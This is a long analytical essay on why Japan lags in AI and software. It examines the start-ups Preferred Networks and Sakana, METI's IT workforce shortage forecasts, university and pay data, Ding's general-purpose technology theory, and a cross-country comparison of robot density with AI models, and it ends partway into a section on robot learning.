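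*Preferred Networks eyes an IPO* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company is considering a stock market listing because manufacturing AI chips in large numbers now costs more than designing them. In October, the Japanese government research agency NEDO selected Preferred Networks and the chip designer Tenstorrent to develop processors that combine electronics with optical technology (Preferred Networks, *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project*, 2026).

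Its newest language model shows how much local specialisation can achieve. PLaMo 3.0 Fin, released in November 2026, has 8 billion weights and extra training on financial data, mainly from Japan. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) gives these average scores on a test of financial knowledge in Japanese:

| Model | Developer's country | Average score |
|---|---|---|
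| Ministral 3 14B | France | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | China | 60.1 |
| PLaMo 3.0 Fin | Japan | 55.8 |
| PLaMo before the extra training | Japan | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | United States | 45.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | United States | 43.0 |

The extra training raised PLaMo's score by 7.8 points, but two foreign models still did better. PLaMo beat the Chinese model by 14 points on questions from Japan's exam for securities salespeople, where knowledge of local rules matters most. Japanese data therefore gave it an advantage on a specific subject but not on financial knowledge in general. These models are all small, so the test does not measure how far Japan is from the world's best systems.

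Preferred Networks also used its own MN-Core 2 chips for one stage of the training but relied on Nvidia chips for the other two.

### Sakana AI

Sakana AI has grown faster and in a different way. A former Google researcher and others founded it in Tokyo in 2023, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion within a year, according to *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026). Citing Nikkei Asia, 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 Sakana AI 最早 2027 秋 IPO* that the valuation had reached 400 billion yen by November 2025.

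Preferred Networks spent its early years working with industrial partners and now makes its own chips. Sakana has released routing models, which pass each request to whichever of several other models seems best suited to it. This lets a company offer a strong service without first paying to train a very large model, but the service then depends on those other models. Sakana plans to release a small model of its own in spring 2027 and larger ones later. Its technology is a candidate for use by Japan's Self-Defense Forces.

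Sakana's success shows that a new company in Japan can attract both specialists and investors. It provides little evidence of how well Japan's large companies train people for AI, because Sakana's founders brought their experience to Tokyo from the American industry.

### Demand and finance

The structure of Japanese companies may have been as much a result of Japan's position as a cause of it. If customers want tailored systems and refuse to pay separately for software, it makes sense for a computer maker to employ contractors and give the software away. It also makes sense for engineers to stay with large companies if investors rarely fund start-ups. Under those conditions, changing the managers would have made little difference.

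MITI's package programme supports this argument, since the government paid for standard programs and customers still did not want them. Cusumano points out that, like Japan, most of Europe, India and China produced far more custom software than packages, and concludes that "the most unusual software business is found in the U.S." Japan's system integrators are therefore less unusual than they seem, and the absence of a Japanese Microsoft needs less explanation.

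But customers' preferences could change. Japanese companies expected free software partly because computer makers had given it to them for years. American customers had also received free software from IBM, but they began paying once IBM charged for it separately. Japanese companies also bought American databases and operating systems, which suggests that some would have bought good Japanese packages.

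Video games are the most useful exception. Nintendo and Sony sold games around the world while operating under the same labour laws and financial system as NEC and Fujitsu. Their customers were millions of households that all wanted the same product, and a single console gave developers a large market. Nintendo and Sony's success makes it unlikely that Japanese employment practices or attitudes to creativity ruled out good software. The kind of customer and the lack of a shared computer standard are more plausible explanations for the weakness of other Japanese software.

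The evidence on finance is harder to interpret. Hagiu wrote in 2005 that Japan had less venture capital than the United States, but government measures had narrowed the gap. Investment in Japanese AI companies was still very low twenty years later. Investors may have been too cautious, or they may have seen few companies that could compete abroad. The rapid rise in the value of Preferred Networks and Sakana suggests that money was available for an exceptional company. Raising the much larger sums needed to manufacture chips or train the biggest models was harder, and both companies are now seeking to raise more on the stock market.

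## Surveys of education and work: the supply of software and AI specialists

Even a well-funded Japanese company needed people who could build learning systems. Statistics on students, jobs and pay help show whether universities trained too few such people or companies wanted too few, although most of the detailed surveys date from after 2012.

### University places and research money

Japan's first university departments of computing opened in 1970, at Kyoto and Osaka among other universities, and the University of Tokyo opened one in 1975. Japan started eight years after the United States, where Purdue University opened the first department in 1962, but well before the personal computer.

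Expanding the new departments was harder than opening them. The education ministry controlled how many places national universities had, and a university that wanted thirty more students in computing often had to take the places from another department. Mechanical and electrical engineering were much older, and their professors had no reason to give places up. It is hard to tell exactly how computing compared with them in size, because the ministry's school statistics grouped information engineering with electrical and communications engineering.

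Anderson and Myers reported in *Science* in 1992 that Japanese university research was also underfunded. This affected every subject, but it probably hurt machine learning more than robotics, because robot makers could do their research in company laboratories, whereas university groups did much of the early work on deep networks.

Arab News' *Japan to have shortage of 270,000 AI and IoT engineers by 2030* reports, citing the newspaper Nikkei, that 29,000 people graduated in natural science, mathematics and statistics in Japan in 2018, and ten times as many in the United States. This comparison needs care because the category leaves out engineering, which many Japanese programmers studied. The same article puts the number of engineers in Japan's information industry at 1.22 million in 2020, the fourth-highest in the world.

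University courses also fell short of employers' needs in fields other than software. In fiscal 2017, METI surveyed companies and about 3,000 working adults. According to Univ Journal, mechanical engineering and IT each mattered to the work of more people than had studied them at university. Japan therefore succeeded in mechanical engineering despite a shortage of university-trained people, perhaps because companies taught it well themselves.

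### Doctoral students and what employers pay

The number of people starting doctoral courses in Japan fell from a record of about 18,000 in 2003 to about 14,000 in 2022, and has recovered a little since. These totals cover all subjects, so they don't show how many people trained in machine learning. But the decline came at a bad time, as deep learning was growing from a university specialty into an industry. Graduate students contributed to that growth, including two of the three people behind the Toronto network of 2012.

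Large Japanese companies usually hired engineers after a master's degree. A student who stayed for a doctorate gave up three years of salary and could not count on earning more afterwards. For *DX 動向 2026* (2026), Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, received answers from managers and IT departments at 1,799 companies. While 54.0 percent said their company encouraged people to learn new skills, only 32.3 percent said it reflected high skill in pay. The question was about skills in general, so it is only indirect evidence about doctorates.

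Some companies have broken with the usual pay scales. NEC announced in 2019 that it would pay exceptional young researchers more than 10 million yen a year. METI put the average for IT workers at about 6 million yen, according to Weekly BCN's *DX実現に向けたシナリオ* (2019). METI thought this average could roughly double if companies spent less of their IT budgets on maintaining old systems and more on new business.

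Stanford HAI's migration figures for 2025 show no net loss of specialists from Japan, so they do not support emigration as another explanation. They also show no net gain, although Japan has offered a points-based visa for highly skilled foreigners since 2012.

### Where IT specialists work

In 2020, 73.6 percent of Japan's IT specialists worked for IT companies, and the rest worked for the banks, manufacturers, shops and other organisations that use IT. In the United States, only 35.1 percent worked for IT companies in 2021. Mizuho Bank (2025) takes these figures from IPA. The Japanese proportion had hardly changed since 2015, when it was 72.0 percent.

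IPA (2023) counted 1,253,930 people in information processing and communications in the 2020 census. If about a quarter of them worked outside IT companies, all of Japan's other employers together had roughly 330,000 specialists. The real concentration in IT companies is probably a little lower, because many large Japanese companies run their computers through subsidiaries, and a bank's IT subsidiary counts as an IT company even if the bank is its only customer.

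This division of labour matters more for machine learning than for payroll software, because an employee can keep correcting a model, while a contractor may need a new agreement whenever the results change the plan.

### What companies said they needed

The All Japan Information Learning Promotion Association's *人材・AIの導入動向* summarises a survey of Japanese companies that buy IT systems. About half said they did not need researchers who could develop advanced algorithms or write academic papers, and about half said the same of developers who could build AI software. But 70.1 percent were short of employees who knew the business and understood enough AI to introduce it.

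These companies were interested in AI but expected others to build it. An earlier white paper on AI, which the association cites, suggested that companies could turn to university researchers and AI contractors when necessary. American companies were much more satisfied with the number of AI specialists they had. For every type of specialist in the survey, over 60 percent said they had plenty or a reasonable number.

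IPA found in 2026 that 85.5 percent of Japanese companies pursuing "digital transformation" (using digital technology to change how a business works) had too few people to lead it. The proportion with a severe shortage had fallen to 50.1 percent, from 62.1 percent two years earlier.

Companies may be poor judges of their own shortages. Of the companies surveyed, 52.8 percent had not worked out which skills they needed, and 76.1 percent had no standard for assessing digital staff. Among companies that had not identified the skills, 64.0 percent reported a severe shortage of good people, compared with 40.6 percent of those that had. Companies with vague requirements may exaggerate their shortages or fail to recognise good candidates.

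Their budgets were also small. Of the companies that were using, testing or considering AI, 49.5 percent spent less than 0.3 percent of sales on it. For a company with sales of 10 billion yen, that is less than 30 million yen, roughly the combined pay of five average IT workers.

An earlier comparison with the United States also suggests that Japan was even shorter of investment than of AI workers. According to a talk summarised by JIPDEC (2019), the United States had seven times as many AI workers as Japan and invested 60 times as much. On those figures, American investment per AI worker was almost nine times as high. The summary does not identify the survey or define an AI worker, so the figures are useful only as a rough guide to the difference.

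### How METI arrived at 790,000

METI's best-known forecast, first published in 2016, is that Japan could be short of up to about 790,000 IT workers by 2030. *IT 人材需給に関する調査* (2019), which the consultancy Mizuho Information & Research Institute produced for the ministry, revised the calculation and arrived at almost the same maximum.

The consultancy counted three census occupations: system consultants and designers, software writers, and other information processing and communications engineers. It left out most people who used IT in sales, production or other business departments. It started with the 994,070 workers in the 2015 census, made each age group a year older, subtracted workers who left for other occupations, and added new graduates and workers who came from other occupations. The result was a projected supply of 1.13 million in 2030.

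To estimate demand, the consultancy used a survey of 3,000 IT companies and 3,000 user companies, of which 2,173 replied. They were asked how short of staff they were, and their answers implied that 220,000 people were missing in 2018. Adding these to the existing workforce gave a demand of 1.25 million. The consultancy then allowed for growth in the IT market and in the amount of work each person could do:

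demand in 2030 = demand in 2018 × market growth ÷ productivity growth

In the highest case, the market grew by 66.8 percent over twelve years and productivity by 0.7 percent a year, or 8.7 percent in all. Demand was therefore 1.25 million × 1.668 / 1.087, or about 1.92 million. Subtracting the supply of 1.13 million leaves a shortage of about 790,000.

The consultancy published nine cases, combining three rates of market growth with three assumptions about productivity:

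| Productivity growth a year | Market grows 1% a year | Market grows about 2.7% a year | Market grows about 4.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 164,000 short | 449,000 short | 787,000 short |
| 2.4% | 72,000 too many | 161,000 short | 438,000 short |
| Rate needed to close the gap | 1.84% | 3.54% | 5.23% |

The highest rate of market growth came from the companies' own expectations, which started at about 9 percent a year. The lowest followed economic growth and commercial forecasts, and the middle rate was halfway between the two. METI's summary led with the middle estimate, a shortfall of 450,000. EN-ICHI's *Japan Faces an IT Talent Shortfall of 790,000* (2023) instead put the maximum in its headline, without "up to", and Tohoku Gakuin University used the maximum to attract students.

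METI's 2016 and 2019 estimates of the maximum shortage matched by coincidence. In 2016 METI expected a supply of 860,000 and a demand of up to 1.65 million. By 2019 it had raised both figures by about 270,000, so the difference stayed the same.

A more serious weakness is that the forecast leaves out the effect of pay. The consultancy acknowledged that a shortage would normally raise wages and attract more workers, but reasoned that people in other occupations could not easily move into IT. The forecast therefore shows how many people companies would want if pay had no effect on supply or demand. For example, a company that says it lacks ten programmers may want only three if it has to pay them twice as much.

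### How the forecast has aged

The supply forecast soon proved too low. The consultancy had expected the number of IT workers to rise by 6.6 percent between 2015 and 2020, but by IPA's count it rose by 20 percent. The totals are not strictly comparable, because IPA's figure for 2015 is about 50,000 higher than the consultancy's. Yet even from the consultancy's lower 2015 figure, 20 percent growth would give 1.19 million workers in 2020, more than the consultancy expected in 2030.

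The number of new graduates entering IT jobs in 2023 was also higher than forecast. The forecast was about 36,000, while Mizuho Bank reports about 50,000. Both figures are based on the education ministry's school survey, but they may cover different types of school.

AI has made the productivity assumption look even more doubtful. If productivity grew by only 0.7 percent a year until 2024, closing the middle gap by 2030 would require growth of about 6.5 percent a year, and closing the largest would require about 10 percent. Before AI could write much code, either rate would have seemed very high. An analyst interviewed by Recruit College Management (2026), a magazine for university managers, estimates that AI could take over more than half of a computer systems analyst's working time but only 6 percent of an IT project manager's. A systems analyst who needs half as long for the same work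 is twice as productive, which is more than enough to close the largest gap in that occupation. But cheaper software may lead companies to order much more of it.

Hoshino (2026), an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, forecasts in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* that if software AI spreads fully, Japan will have a surplus of 380,000 system consultants and designers, 200,000 software writers and 140,000 other IT engineers by 2050. The forecast assumes that demand for such work would otherwise grow by only 0.2 percent a year and that AI creates no new jobs. Those assumptions make a forecast of a surplus likely, just as the expectation of rapid market growth made a forecast of a shortage likely in 2019.

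METI now worries more about where specialists work. Its *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026) forecasts that Japan will lack 3.39 million people to put AI and robots to use in 2040. Manufacturing would be 1.25 million short, while the information and communications industry would have 1.02 million too many. This category of workers includes mechanical engineers as well as IT engineers, and the forecast depends on a large rise in investment. It also extrapolates from past employment trends, so it partly carries today's concentration of specialists in IT companies forward to 2040.

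This forecast changed a great deal in a year. China Daily (2025) gave METI's first version as a demand of 4.98 million and a supply of 1.72 million. After METI refined its method and categories, those figures rose to 7.82 million and 4.43 million. The shortage moved only from 3.26 million to 3.39 million, but that stability does not show that the supply and demand estimates are reliable.

JEITA, the electronics industry's trade association, is more cautious. Its report *IT・ソフトウェア産業の魅力向上施策に関する調査* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict specifically how to train IT workers for an age of generative AI, but that the kind of people companies need will very likely change greatly.

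### Too few AI specialists

METI's 2019 summary has a separate forecast for AI workers. METI counted 11,000 of them in 2018, a quarter of the 44,000 that companies wanted. It expected 120,000 by 2030, which would leave a shortage of 12,000 if demand for AI grew by 10.3 percent a year, or of 124,000 if it grew by 16.1 percent.

Few of these people were researchers like those who built the Toronto network. METI counted developers of AI software and people who planned or sold AI products, but not researchers at universities. Companies also supplied much of the information about how many people they would train, and they could easily overstate their plans. Still, a workforce of 11,000 was small for the world's third-largest economy six years after the 2012 ImageNet contest.

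Retraining could ease the shortage of specialists without changing the total number of IT workers. In its middle case, METI expected Japan to be short of 450,000 IT workers in 2030 if between 2 and 6 percent of conventional IT workers retrained each year. Of the missing workers, 270,000 would be specialists in AI and connected devices. If only 1 percent retrained each year, Japan would lack 550,000 of these specialists but have 100,000 more conventional workers than it needed to maintain old systems.

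### New faculties, a fund and AI for every student

Shiga University opened Japan's first faculty of data science in 2017, and many other universities followed. In its 2019 AI strategy, the government aimed for all graduates of universities and technical colleges, about 500,000 people a year, to learn the basics of mathematics, data science and AI by 2025, and for half of them to be able to apply AI in their own subjects. It aimed to train only about 2,000 experts a year, so most of the effort went into teaching many people the basics.

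Informatics became a compulsory high school subject in 2022 and part of the national university entrance examination in January 2025.

In September 2022 a government council recommended raising the proportion of students in science and engineering from 35 percent to about 50 percent within ten years. EN-ICHI also reports that national universities were introducing admission places reserved for women. The government also set up a fund of about 300 billion yen to help universities and technical colleges open or expand departments in growing fields. Matsuyama University used the fund to open a faculty of informatics in April 2025, working with 76 companies and other organisations, according to METI.

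METI's forecast helped universities make the case for such departments. Sugiyama Jogakuen University, for example, attached it to an application for a department of information design, as the document list in its *審査意見への対応を記載した書類(6 月)* shows. The university also surveyed employers about whether they would hire its graduates, which was probably better evidence for a single department than a national forecast.

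It is too early to judge most of these reforms by graduates' careers. Matsuyama's first informatics students will normally finish in March 2029, and by then AI may have changed the entry-level jobs they were expected to fill. The education ministry and METI are already adjusting their approach. Under their joint plan of February 2026, they want to approve new departments faster, make it easier to recruit teachers from industry and encourage companies to hire people with doctorates.

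### Scarce talent as cause or response

The best evidence that demand limited supply is the number of new graduates entering IT jobs, which fell from 36,239 in 2008 to 21,618 in 2011, according to figures in Mizuho Information & Research Institute's report. Companies cut recruitment after the financial crisis, and graduates went elsewhere; universities could not have lost 40 percent of their capacity to train programmers in three years. When companies wanted more people again, the number recovered and eventually rose well above its earlier peak.

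This makes it hard to blame the education system for a general shortage of programmers in the years just before deep learning took off. Companies were hiring fewer graduates than a few years earlier. Many put a low value on skill, and half saw no need for AI researchers or developers, which is consistent with weak demand. Students who chose mechanical engineering or banking over these jobs were responding sensibly.

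The same reasoning is less convincing for researchers. A company can teach a graduate to program in months, but a specialist in neural networks may need five years of postgraduate study with a supervisor who knows the subject. Japanese universities had few such supervisors when demand for specialists rose suddenly after 2012. Even much higher pay could have quickly increased the number of specialists in Japan only by attracting them from abroad, where Google and Facebook were bidding for the same people.

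Low demand in earlier decades had helped to create that scarcity. If employers had rewarded doctorates, more students would probably have taken them, and more would have become professors. But supply would still have grown slowly, whatever companies paid, because the ministry controlled the number of university places and research was poorly funded. Weak demand therefore explains most of the shortage of ordinary software staff before 2012. The lack of AI researchers became a separate obstacle after that.

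## Comparing countries: what leading one industry does for a general technology

A shortage of programmers affects more than the software industry, because banks, shops and hospitals also need people who can put computers to use. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2021) argues that weak use of computers across the economy kept Japan from overtaking the United States, even though Japanese companies were very good at making them. His theory, which he developed into a book in 2024, is about national wealth, not AI, but it bears directly on whether strength in one industry, such as robotics, should carry over to a more general technology.

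### Two theories of how countries get ahead

Many scholars of international politics think that a country rises by dominating leading sectors, which are new industries that grow fast after a technical breakthrough. The country's companies sell the new product first and earn monopoly profits until competitors catch up. By this account, Britain rose through cotton textiles, and Germany later challenged Britain through chemicals.

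Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. They keep improving, have uses in many industries, and need further inventions to become fully useful. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he explained to Schneider that factories once drove all their machines from a central steam engine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only after utilities built central power stations and factory owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

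| Question | Leading sectors | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| When do the gains come? | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| What matters most? | Inventing and controlling new products | Adopting the technology widely |
| Where does growth appear? | In a few new industries | Across much of the economy |
| Whom does a country need? | Top researchers | Many competent engineers |

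A small productivity gain across many industries can add more to an economy than a large gain in one. If a new industry makes up 3 percent of an economy and raises its own productivity by 50 percent, the whole economy gains about 1.5 percent. A technology that raises productivity by only 5 percent in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy adds about 3 percent.

Adoption on that scale takes many competent users, so Ding's theory depends on skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that train them. British mechanics' institutes trained people through evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, as computer science degrees did by the late twentieth century. Both taught ordinary engineers a shared set of methods, which Ding thinks mattered more than producing exceptional inventors like James Watt.

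### German dyes and American chemical engineering

In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes. Its universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research, and in 1890 it had twice as many academic chemists as Britain. But Ding argues that the United States eventually gained more from chemistry than Germany did.

American engineers noticed that different industries repeat the same basic steps, such as condensing a vapour or crystallising a solid, and called these steps unit operations. MIT and other universities taught them as part of a new subject, chemical engineering, so a graduate could work in food processing, glass or oil refining without learning each trade from the beginning. German companies kept chemists and mechanical engineers apart, and German universities did not make chemical engineering a separate subject until after the Second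 World War.

Training many engineers was not enough by itself. Between the wars, Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per person than the United States, but its universities had weak links with industry and the idea of unit operations spread less there.

The chemical example is only supporting evidence for Ding's theory. He acknowledges that most of the economic gains from chemistry came after the United States had overtaken Britain, so they cannot explain why it did. But the example is a useful parallel to Japanese robotics. German chemists knew a great deal about dyes, as Japanese engineers did about robot arms, and much of that knowledge was of little use in other industries.

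### Japan's electronics lead and its slump

Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Its companies held 76 percent of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. Between 1984 and 1990, American companies lost market share in 35 of 37 electronics categories, and by 1990 Japan made more of the world's computers than the United States did. Ding notes that other scholars also listed robotics as a possible leading sector, but he considers computers, chips and consumer electronics more important to Japan's chances.

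Japan's output per person reached 81 percent of the American level in 1990 but fell to 73 percent by 2007. Its total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, came within 5 percent of the American level in 1991. It grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1991, but by only 0.2 percent a year in the 1990s.

Ding traces much of the difference to the industries that used computers. In the industries that made information technology, productivity growth accelerated about as much in Japan as in the United States. Services that relied heavily on the technology added just over 0.6 percentage points to Japan's yearly growth in labour productivity in 1990–95, but less than 0.2 points in 1996–2000. Over the same periods, their contribution in the United States rose from just over 0.2 points to more than 1.2. South Korea had invented less in computing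 than Japan but overtook it in computer use during the 1990s.

These figures support Ding's account of the late 1990s better than his account of the whole decade. In the first half of the 1990s, computer-using services added about three times as much to growth in Japan as in the United States, yet Japan's slowdown had already begun, so something else must have started it. The obvious candidate is the collapse of share and land prices, and Ding himself told Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy had contributed. The recovery fits his theory better, because Japanese productivity growth picked up after 2000 as computers spread to more industries, at least five years later than in the United States.

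### Did skills slow the spread of computers?

Ding blames the delay mainly on a lack of software engineers. American universities awarded more than three times as many undergraduate computer science degrees in 1989 as in 1979. By 2007, about 20 percent of American software engineers had a graduate degree, compared with 10 percent in Japan. Japan's Information Processing Society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following an American revision made six years earlier. The American government contributed to the country's advantage through DARPA, which had helped to create university centres for computer science from the 1960s.

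Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ding dates the University of Tokyo's separate computer science department to 1991, 26 years after Stanford's, but Tokyo already had a department of information science in 1975. He also relies on Arora and colleagues' estimates of new IT workers, so the two studies are not independent evidence of a shortage.

Another explanation is that Japan led the wrong sectors. On this view, software and chip design had become the new leading sector, and the United States dominated it. Intel sold 83 percent of the world's microprocessors in 1996, and Microsoft had 80 percent of the operating system market in 1995, according to Kim (2002), in *Hardware Institutions for Software Technologies*. Ding objects that a country can be home to the largest software companies and still use software badly. Microsoft and Intel often withheld information about planned products,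 which made it harder for other industries to build on them. The gains in American services are good evidence for Ding's objection, because a shop or bank could buy the same software in Japan or the United States.

### From national productivity to AI models

Ding's theory does not explain who builds the best AI models. In his chemical example, the country with the best scientists gained less than the country that trained more engineers to apply the science. By the same reasoning, Japan could let American companies train the large models and still grow faster, if its own companies made better use of them.

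The theory can explain why Japan lacks leading models only if it also includes the internet platforms whose data and advertising income supported AI research. A country could use computers widely and still lack such platforms. Canada had the specialists who made deep networks work but no company on Google's scale to employ them.

This extra step looks more like leading-sector theory. Adoption helped create the market for internet platforms, but a few companies dominated that fast-growing industry and used the profits to pay for AI research and enter the next one. Ding's theory therefore explains how a country gains many programmers and computer users better than it explains why a handful of American companies moved ahead of everyone else.

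### Objections to the theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a joint review of Ding's book, to which Ding wrote a reply. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, agrees that earlier writers paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology before it has spread. Ding answers that patents offer some guidance. One method is to count how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary.

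If industrial robots are a general-purpose technology, Japan is a serious counterexample to Ding's theory. It used more robots than any other country for about thirty years, so it led in spreading the technology, yet it still had a decade of almost no productivity growth. The best defence of the theory is that robots stayed mostly in factories, while the services that lagged in Japan had little use for them. That defence is reasonable, but it shows how easily someone can protect a theory of this kind from a bad result by reclassifying the technology.

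Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a similar problem about skills. They want Ding to specify in advance which features make a training system effective, instead of inferring them from the outcome. If American universities count as good because computers spread quickly in the United States, the argument is circular. Ding concedes that he did not specify the exact features, but suggests that decentralised systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes. That would fit Japan, where the education ministry controlled the number of places at national universities.

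David Kang argues that Japan could never have matched the United States because it had only a third as many people and would have needed three times the American output per person. Ding points out that Japan actually had about half as many people. Kang's argument still has some force, because Japan would have needed twice the American output per person.

Ding replies that he is interested in a combination of size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real by that standard. He puts Japan's output per person at around 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output at 71 percent. These figures cannot both use the same method, because Japan had half the American population, so 85 percent per person gives a total of only about 42 percent. The higher figure probably comes from converting yen at market exchange rates, which were very favourable to Japan at the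 time. Kang is therefore closer to right about size than Ding's reply suggests. Size may matter even more for AI, because a large home market brings both income and data.

### Which institutions suit which technologies

Ding compares whole economies, so his theory explains little about why one country succeeds in some industries and fails in others. In *Industrial governance structures, innovation strategies, and the case of Japan*, Kitschelt (1991) starts from those differences and argues that each kind of technology favours a particular way of organising companies and their relations with government.

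Kitschelt borrows two properties from the sociologist Charles Perrow. One is how tightly the parts of a system depend on each other, as in a nuclear power station, where a fault in one part can quickly affect the rest. The other is how well engineers can predict what a change will do. Software ties up little money in any single product because programmers can reuse their techniques in the next one, but its results are hard to predict. Kitschelt quotes two specialists on Japan who found slower progress in fields such as jet aircraft design, where the theory was very complex, and advanced software, where the direction of research was hard to foresee.

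Kim applies this idea to personal computers. The Japanese government used much the same policies for hardware and software, including joint research, protection from imports and financial incentives. Japanese companies became world leaders in memory chips, flat screens and disk drives but had less than 10 percent of the world market for packaged software in the early 1990s. Kim concludes that Japan tried to compete in software with institutions that suited hardware.

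Language is an alternative explanation for the same pattern. Japanese computers needed special designs to handle Japanese characters, and each maker developed its own. These designs protected the makers from foreign competitors but left them with little to sell abroad. About 80 percent of the personal computers Japan produced in the 1990s were sold in Japan. Software for these machines would have had few foreign buyers even if Japanese companies had organised themselves like American ones.

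Kitschelt offered his account as a set of hypotheses, not a rigorous test. It fits robots and early neural networks fairly well. Engineers could make a robot arm more precise in small, measurable steps, whereas nobody knew in 2005 whether deep networks would ever be useful. It fits the period after 2012 less well, when the value of deep networks was clear and progress began to depend on spending huge sums on processors. This should have favored large companies, but large Japanese companies still did not take the lead.

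### Gradual and radical innovation

In Ding's description, Peter Hall and David Soskice divide rich countries into two groups. In coordinated market economies such as Germany and Japan, companies train workers in skills specific to their industry, which favours gradual improvement. In liberal market economies such as the United States, workers have more general skills, which favours radical innovation. On this view, Japan should do well in robots and badly in software.

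Hall and Soskice's patent evidence covered only two countries, Germany and the United States, in 1983–84 and 1993–94. Germany specialised in fields where innovation was gradual, and the United States in fields where it was radical. The political scientist Mark Taylor examined all the countries in Hall and Soskice's two groups from 1963 to 1999 and found that the pattern did not hold. To estimate how radical each patent was, he weighted it by how often later patents cited it. By this measure, Japan ranked second, behind the United States.

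Taylor's result is strong evidence that Japan produced many influential inventions, but it does not show that the typical Japanese invention was radical. A country with 1,000 patents cited twice each has 2,000 citations, twice as many as a country with 100 patents cited ten times each. Japan's large electronics companies applied for a great many patents. Still, Fukushima's neocognitron and Amari's learning theory were clearly radical, so Japanese institutions are unlikely to have prevented original work.

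Ding adds that general skills differ from one another. In his view, Japan lacked one in particular, software engineering, which Hall and Soskice's division does not single out. Japan did not lack general education, since its average years of schooling and access to universities were improving in this period.

### Robots and AI in six countries

If skill with robots helped or hindered a country in AI, some sign of the effect should appear in countries other than Japan. The table compares robot density in 2016, as the IFR published it at the time, with Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models in 2025. The robot figures are from an earlier year because any effect would take time.

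| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2016 | Notable AI models, 2025 | Models per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 631 | 5 | 10 |
| Germany | 309 | Not shown | – |
| United States | 189 | 50 | 15 |
| Canada | 145 | 1 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 71 | 1 | 1.4 |
| China | 68 | 30 | 2.1 |

Japan's density in 2016 was 303, almost the same as Germany's, and Stanford HAI's country figures leave out both of them.

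Among the five countries with complete figures, robots seem to help when one counts models per person. South Korea and the United States lead on both measures, Canada is in the middle, and Britain and China are at the bottom. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.8 for models per person but about 0.15 for the total number of models.

Germany's count could also change the result, because Stanford HAI's country figures leave out six of the year's notable models. The correlation for models per person stays at about 0.8 if Germany produced all six, but drops to about 0.3 if it produced none. A result that depends so much on one missing number is not evidence that robots help, and it gives even less support to the idea that they hurt.

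China installs far more robots than any other country and is second only to the United States in notable AI models. It is the strongest evidence against the idea that a large robot industry uses up the engineers or investment that AI needs.

South Korea has the highest robot density in the world and also produces many notable machine learning models for its size. This weakens the argument that China can do well in both robotics and machine learning because it is so big. China does have far more engineers than Japan, and it still uses fewer robots relative to its manufacturing workforce than the United States.

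Robot density measures only how many robots a country uses, but Japan was also exceptional at making them. Germany, a major robot maker with a strong car industry, is the closest match in the table. It also has no clear lead in AI models, even though it never had a Fifth Generation project, so that project is less likely to be the main reason Japan did not gain a lead in machine learning.

### Market size, language, capital and migration

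Several other differences between these countries could hide a real effect of robots or create a false one.

Market size fits the totals better than robots do, since the United States and China have by far the largest populations in the table. But a large population is not enough, because India has more people than China and does not appear in Stanford HAI's country figures.

Language explains less of the difference between countries. Britain and Canada share English with the United States but produced one model each, while South Korea, whose language few foreigners speak, produced five.

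Private investment closely matches the totals, with the United States far ahead of China, which is far ahead of Japan and Germany. But investors prefer companies that already seem likely to win, so some of this investment resulted from success rather than causing it.

Migration makes national totals harder to interpret. The United States drew on foreign software engineers for decades, which Ding considers one of its main advantages over Japan. American companies also hired Hinton from Canada and bought DeepMind in Britain, so the low Canadian and British totals understate those countries' contributions. Meanwhile, the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, according to figures Kang cites in Drezner and colleagues. A country can lead without attracting many foreign engineers, as China has, although many Chinese specialists studied or worked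 in the United States.

Six countries are too few to separate these influences statistically. Comparing two similar countries is more informative, and Germany and South Korea make a good pair. Both have many robots, large car industries, their own languages and home markets much smaller than the American one. South Korea had its own search company, Naver, while Germans mostly used Google. That difference fits the argument that internet companies supplied the data, money and engineers for AI. But South Korea also makes advanced memory chips, and one pair cannot show which advantage mattered more.

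## A test now under way: machine learning in robots

Japan's large robot industry gave it little help with image recognition or language, which do not require machines that move. In recent years companies have also begun to train robots on data instead of programming their movements, an approach called robot learning and often marketed as "physical AI". Robot learning needs both good machines and good models, so Japan's early lead in robots is more likely to help it here than in any earlier branch of machine learning.

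### From camera images to movements

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that can control robots in many tasks. The most common kind, a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bracket in the left-hand box". Google DeepMind (2025) says its Gemini Robotics 1.5 turns these inputs into motor commands.

Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise a bracket and a box. They then add demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. A roboticist who devised a set of difficult household tasks explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that an operator typically repeats each task hundreds of times.

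Training then reduces the difference between the network's movements and the operator's. The squared error from the earlier examples causes trouble here, because a task often has more than one right answer. Suppose a cup stands between the robot's hand and the box. In half the demonstrations the operator passes 10 centimetres to the left of the cup, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. If the network predicts a position x, measured from the cup, the mean squared error is:

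error = [(x + 10)² + (x − 10)²] / 2 = x² + 100

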